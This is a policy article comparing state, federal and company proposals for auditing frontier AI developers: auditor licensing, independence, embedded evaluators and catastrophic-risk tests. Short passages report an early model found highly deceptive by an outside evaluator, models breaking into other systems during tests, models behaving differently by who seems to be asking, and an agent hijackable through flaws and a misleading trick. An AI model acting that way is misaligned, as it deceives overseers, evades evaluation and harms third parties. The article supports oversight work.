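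SB 813 creates a category of auditors called independent verification organisations. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements and the criteria for designating these organisations. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks, employs people with enough technical knowledge, and can reach conclusions free from the audited company's control. It must also develop procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, for example over a conflict of interest or a misleading report. Audited companies may pay these organisations at market rates, but payment may not depend on the result.

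The law states that no developer has to hire such an organisation. A company might still do so because, if someone sues it over harm from its AI, an audit that met the state's standards is relevant evidence, though it doesn't settle the case. That is a sensible compromise, since a company that could buy complete protection would look for the most lenient auditor.

In June, an analysis for the California Assembly described a more ambitious earlier version of the bill, in which a new commission would write two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance with the law and another for systems that substantially exceed it. The second set would have given auditors something closer to a test of safety. The signed law omits the commission and both sets of standards. It leaves the agency to identify suitable standards with help from working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers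 from competing AI companies.

AB 1405 applies to auditors more generally. From 1 January 2029, anyone who offers or conducts a covered audit must first register with the state, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. Auditors will pay an annual fee, and the public will be able to report misconduct. The state can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

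Earlier versions of the bill barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars auditors only from seeking or accepting such a job while they take part in the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for a developer could write a lenient report and apply once the audit ends. The law also exempts licensed accountants from some of its reporting and independence rules if they meet certain conditions, because the state's accountancy board already regulates them.

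The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the two laws as working together. The group supports mandatory audits and testified for both bills. Together the laws could produce a supply of credible auditors, but a developer covered by SB 53 can still decline to use them. Illinois, by contrast, requires audits but doesn't designate anyone to do them. Its first audits are due around the time California finishes its criteria, and a year before California's register has to open, so unapproved firms will probably do them.

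Virginia has asked a legislative commission to study licensing for AI auditors, and the study could lead to a bill in early 2027. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, a law firm's review of the 2026 session, lists only SB 813 and AB 1405 under audits and oversight. Any successor to these bills must wait for California's next legislature, which convenes on 7 December 2026.

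### New York, Congress and Anthropic's draft bill

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also relies on disclosure. Cooley notes that the law requires large developers to register, name contacts and help pay for its administration, but does not require them to be audited.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which a bipartisan group introduced on 23 July 2026, would require large developers to have a yearly outside audit of compliance with their own frameworks, much as in Illinois. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their frameworks and safety measures were adequate. The company that blocks 97 per cent of dangerous requests could pass the audit and fail the verification organisation's assessment.

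The bill measures size by spending as well as revenue. Over the previous three years, a large developer must have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large one must have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. A company that earns $100 million a year and has spent $3 billion would be a large developer under this bill but would not be covered in Illinois.

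| | Who picks and pays the auditor | Who licenses the auditor | Who can stop a model on safety grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (enacted) | No audit required | Not applicable | Nobody under these laws |
| Illinois's SB 315 (audits from 2028) | The developer | Nobody | Nobody under this law |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers (bill) | The developer | Nobody | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency |
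| FRONTIER Act, very large developers (bill) | The developer | The Commerce Department | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency |
| Anthropic's proposals (2026) | The developer hires; a June plan added a rating and assignment system | Nobody, under the October draft | A court, at the government's request, under the October draft |

Under the FRONTIER Act, a model's safety measures are adequate if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model should bring benefits worth $40 billion a year and has a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is

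0.01 × $1,000 billion = $10 billion

so the model passes comfortably. If the chance is 5 per cent, the expected loss is $50 billion and the model fails. Nobody can currently estimate such a probability well enough to tell 1 per cent from 5. The test also lets a very useful model carry more risk than a less useful one, and the people who might die in the catastrophe are not necessarily the ones who benefit.

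The bill would require the government to revoke an auditor's licence if models the auditor had approved turned out to be inadequately safe, unless the auditor had reported the fault and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give auditors a reason to report faults rather than overlook them. The threat of losing a licence is weaker if faults are discovered only through disasters, because an auditor who approves a model with a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe has about a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without one. Routine checks of past audits would expose bad ones sooner.

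These organisations would have to report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that an organisation that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a final one. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

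The federal bill would also cover more warning signs. Under SB 315, a developer has to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, while the FRONTIER Act doesn't require an injury. The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026, in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, would probably not have to be reported under SB 315.

In exchange, the bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Its sponsors aimed this clause at the California, New York and Illinois laws. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, presents a single national standard as a way to protect the public without slowing innovation. For the largest developers, the federal duties would be stricter than any state's, so the exchange looks reasonable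 if the government issues the licences promptly. The adequacy assessments would begin a year after the government licensed the first organisation able to take on a client. If it never licensed one, developers would still face compliance audits, but nobody would have to judge whether their measures were adequate.

OpenAI endorsed parts of the bill in September, the first time it had supported a federal requirement for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no action since the House sent the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

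In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should have legal power to block or deter dangerous releases, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports. The company's accompanying plan would require developers to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. It would also include a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to stop companies from shopping for the most lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Of the American plans compared here, Anthropic's is the closest to Gujarat's random assignment.

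On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would need no licence and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend a model and defend the decision afterwards, while under Anthropic's draft the model would stay available until the government had persuaded a judge. That would protect developers from a mistaken or political order, but it could also leave a dangerous model in use for weeks. The draft would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

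### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's proposal of 12 September to embed evaluators in AI companies had the narrower purpose of letting outsiders confirm that companies were slowing the improvement of their models, as he had urged the industry to do. At Anthropic, the evaluators would get access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams.

This could be more useful than what Illinois guarantees. SB 315 entitles auditors to "materials" and doesn't mention interviews, but the auditor Maurice Chiodo considers access to people the most important kind of access. The FRONTIER Act names personnel and systems as well as records. An evaluator who works in the building can also see what happens between yearly audits, such as staff postponing a safety test and then forgetting it.

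Chiodo nevertheless called Amodei's idea of what the work requires "extremely naive". He told Krywko that evaluators with a badge and a desk would go to staff drinks on Fridays, make friends and find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, the emerita law professor, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Neither pointed to a measured effect, but the worry is plausible, and it applies even if a government pays the evaluators.

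Rotating evaluators would help, but each new one would need time to learn the company's systems. If that takes six months and an evaluator leaves after 18, a third of their time is spent learning. Another remedy is to have embedded staff gather the evidence and colleagues who never visit the company write the conclusions. The embedded staff could still soften the evidence they pass on, but they would no longer have to judge people they had befriended.

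The evaluators would have the right to publish their reports, unlike auditors in Illinois, where the developer publishes the report. Chiodo objects that Anthropic could still redact parts of what the evaluators write, and thinks a company that reserves this power in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That goes too far, because some redactions protect the public. If an evaluator finds a wording that gets past the filter on pathogens, publishing it would help the people the filter is meant to stop.

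A better answer is to let someone other than the company review the redactions. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to send the government an unredacted copy of anything it redacts for the public. Officials could then see whether a redaction hid dangerous instructions or an embarrassing result. Anthropic's evaluators would have no such backing unless the company agreed to it, and a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also end their access.

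### What voluntary reviews have found

Developers already let outsiders test some models before release. These tests examine what a model can do and how it behaves, which a compliance audit may never cover, and they have led to fixes. OpenAI reported in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) that US government testers had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a program that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick that misled the model could take over a session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

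Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) recorded that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found so much deception in an early version of the model that it advised against releasing it. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version. Apollo had no power to stop the release, so Anthropic could have ignored its advice. A review can also help before the reviewer begins work. In 2026, Anthropic's staff found a fourth security incident while preparing records for METR.

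An audit can find weaknesses that even a willing developer can't quickly fix. Transluce, for example, found that models change their behaviour according to who seems to be asking. Its leader, Jacob Steinhardt, said of the problem, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

The public learns mainly of the reviews that developers choose to describe, so these cases don't show how often outside review leads to a fix. A developer might receive 40 warnings, act on ten and publish an account of the best three. If developers had to disclose how many faults reviewers reported to them and how many they fixed within 90 days, outsiders could calculate the rate. SB 315 requires developers to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but not what happened to each finding.

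### Whether there are enough auditors

Illinois requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence" and experience of employing or contracting specialists in the safety of frontier models. The number of people this takes may be modest. Suppose eight developers qualify and each audit occupies 15 specialists for four months. The total is

8 × 15 × 4/12 = 40

full-time specialists. If the same developers each needed a team of that size all year, as ongoing assessment under the FRONTIER Act might require, the total would be 120.

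The harder problem is finding auditors who are both expert and independent. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because nobody can audit work they don't understand. Most people with that knowledge learned it at AI companies, which often pay partly in shares and keep hiring them back. Even among the contributors to *Trust but Verify*, one writer has since moved to Anthropic and one adviser to OpenAI.

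Accounting firms have the staff and experience to audit controls. They did most of the EU's first platform audits, and California's exemption for accountants will make it easier for them to enter this market. They would need technical knowledge from outside specialists, and the FRONTIER Act would let a licensed organisation subcontract parts of an assessment to such specialists while staying responsible for the whole. For example, an accounting firm could check who approved a release while a biology laboratory tested whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

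More auditors won't help much without agreement on how to do the work. SB 315 requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Krywko reports that no standard exists for a rigorous audit of a frontier developer. One auditor might accept a signed test record while another reruns the test, and both could claim to have followed the law. Illinois could make audits more consistent before 2028 by publishing guidance on how much testing it expects. From 2027 it will charge large developers for the cost of administering the Act, and those charges could also pay for staff to recheck some of the audits.
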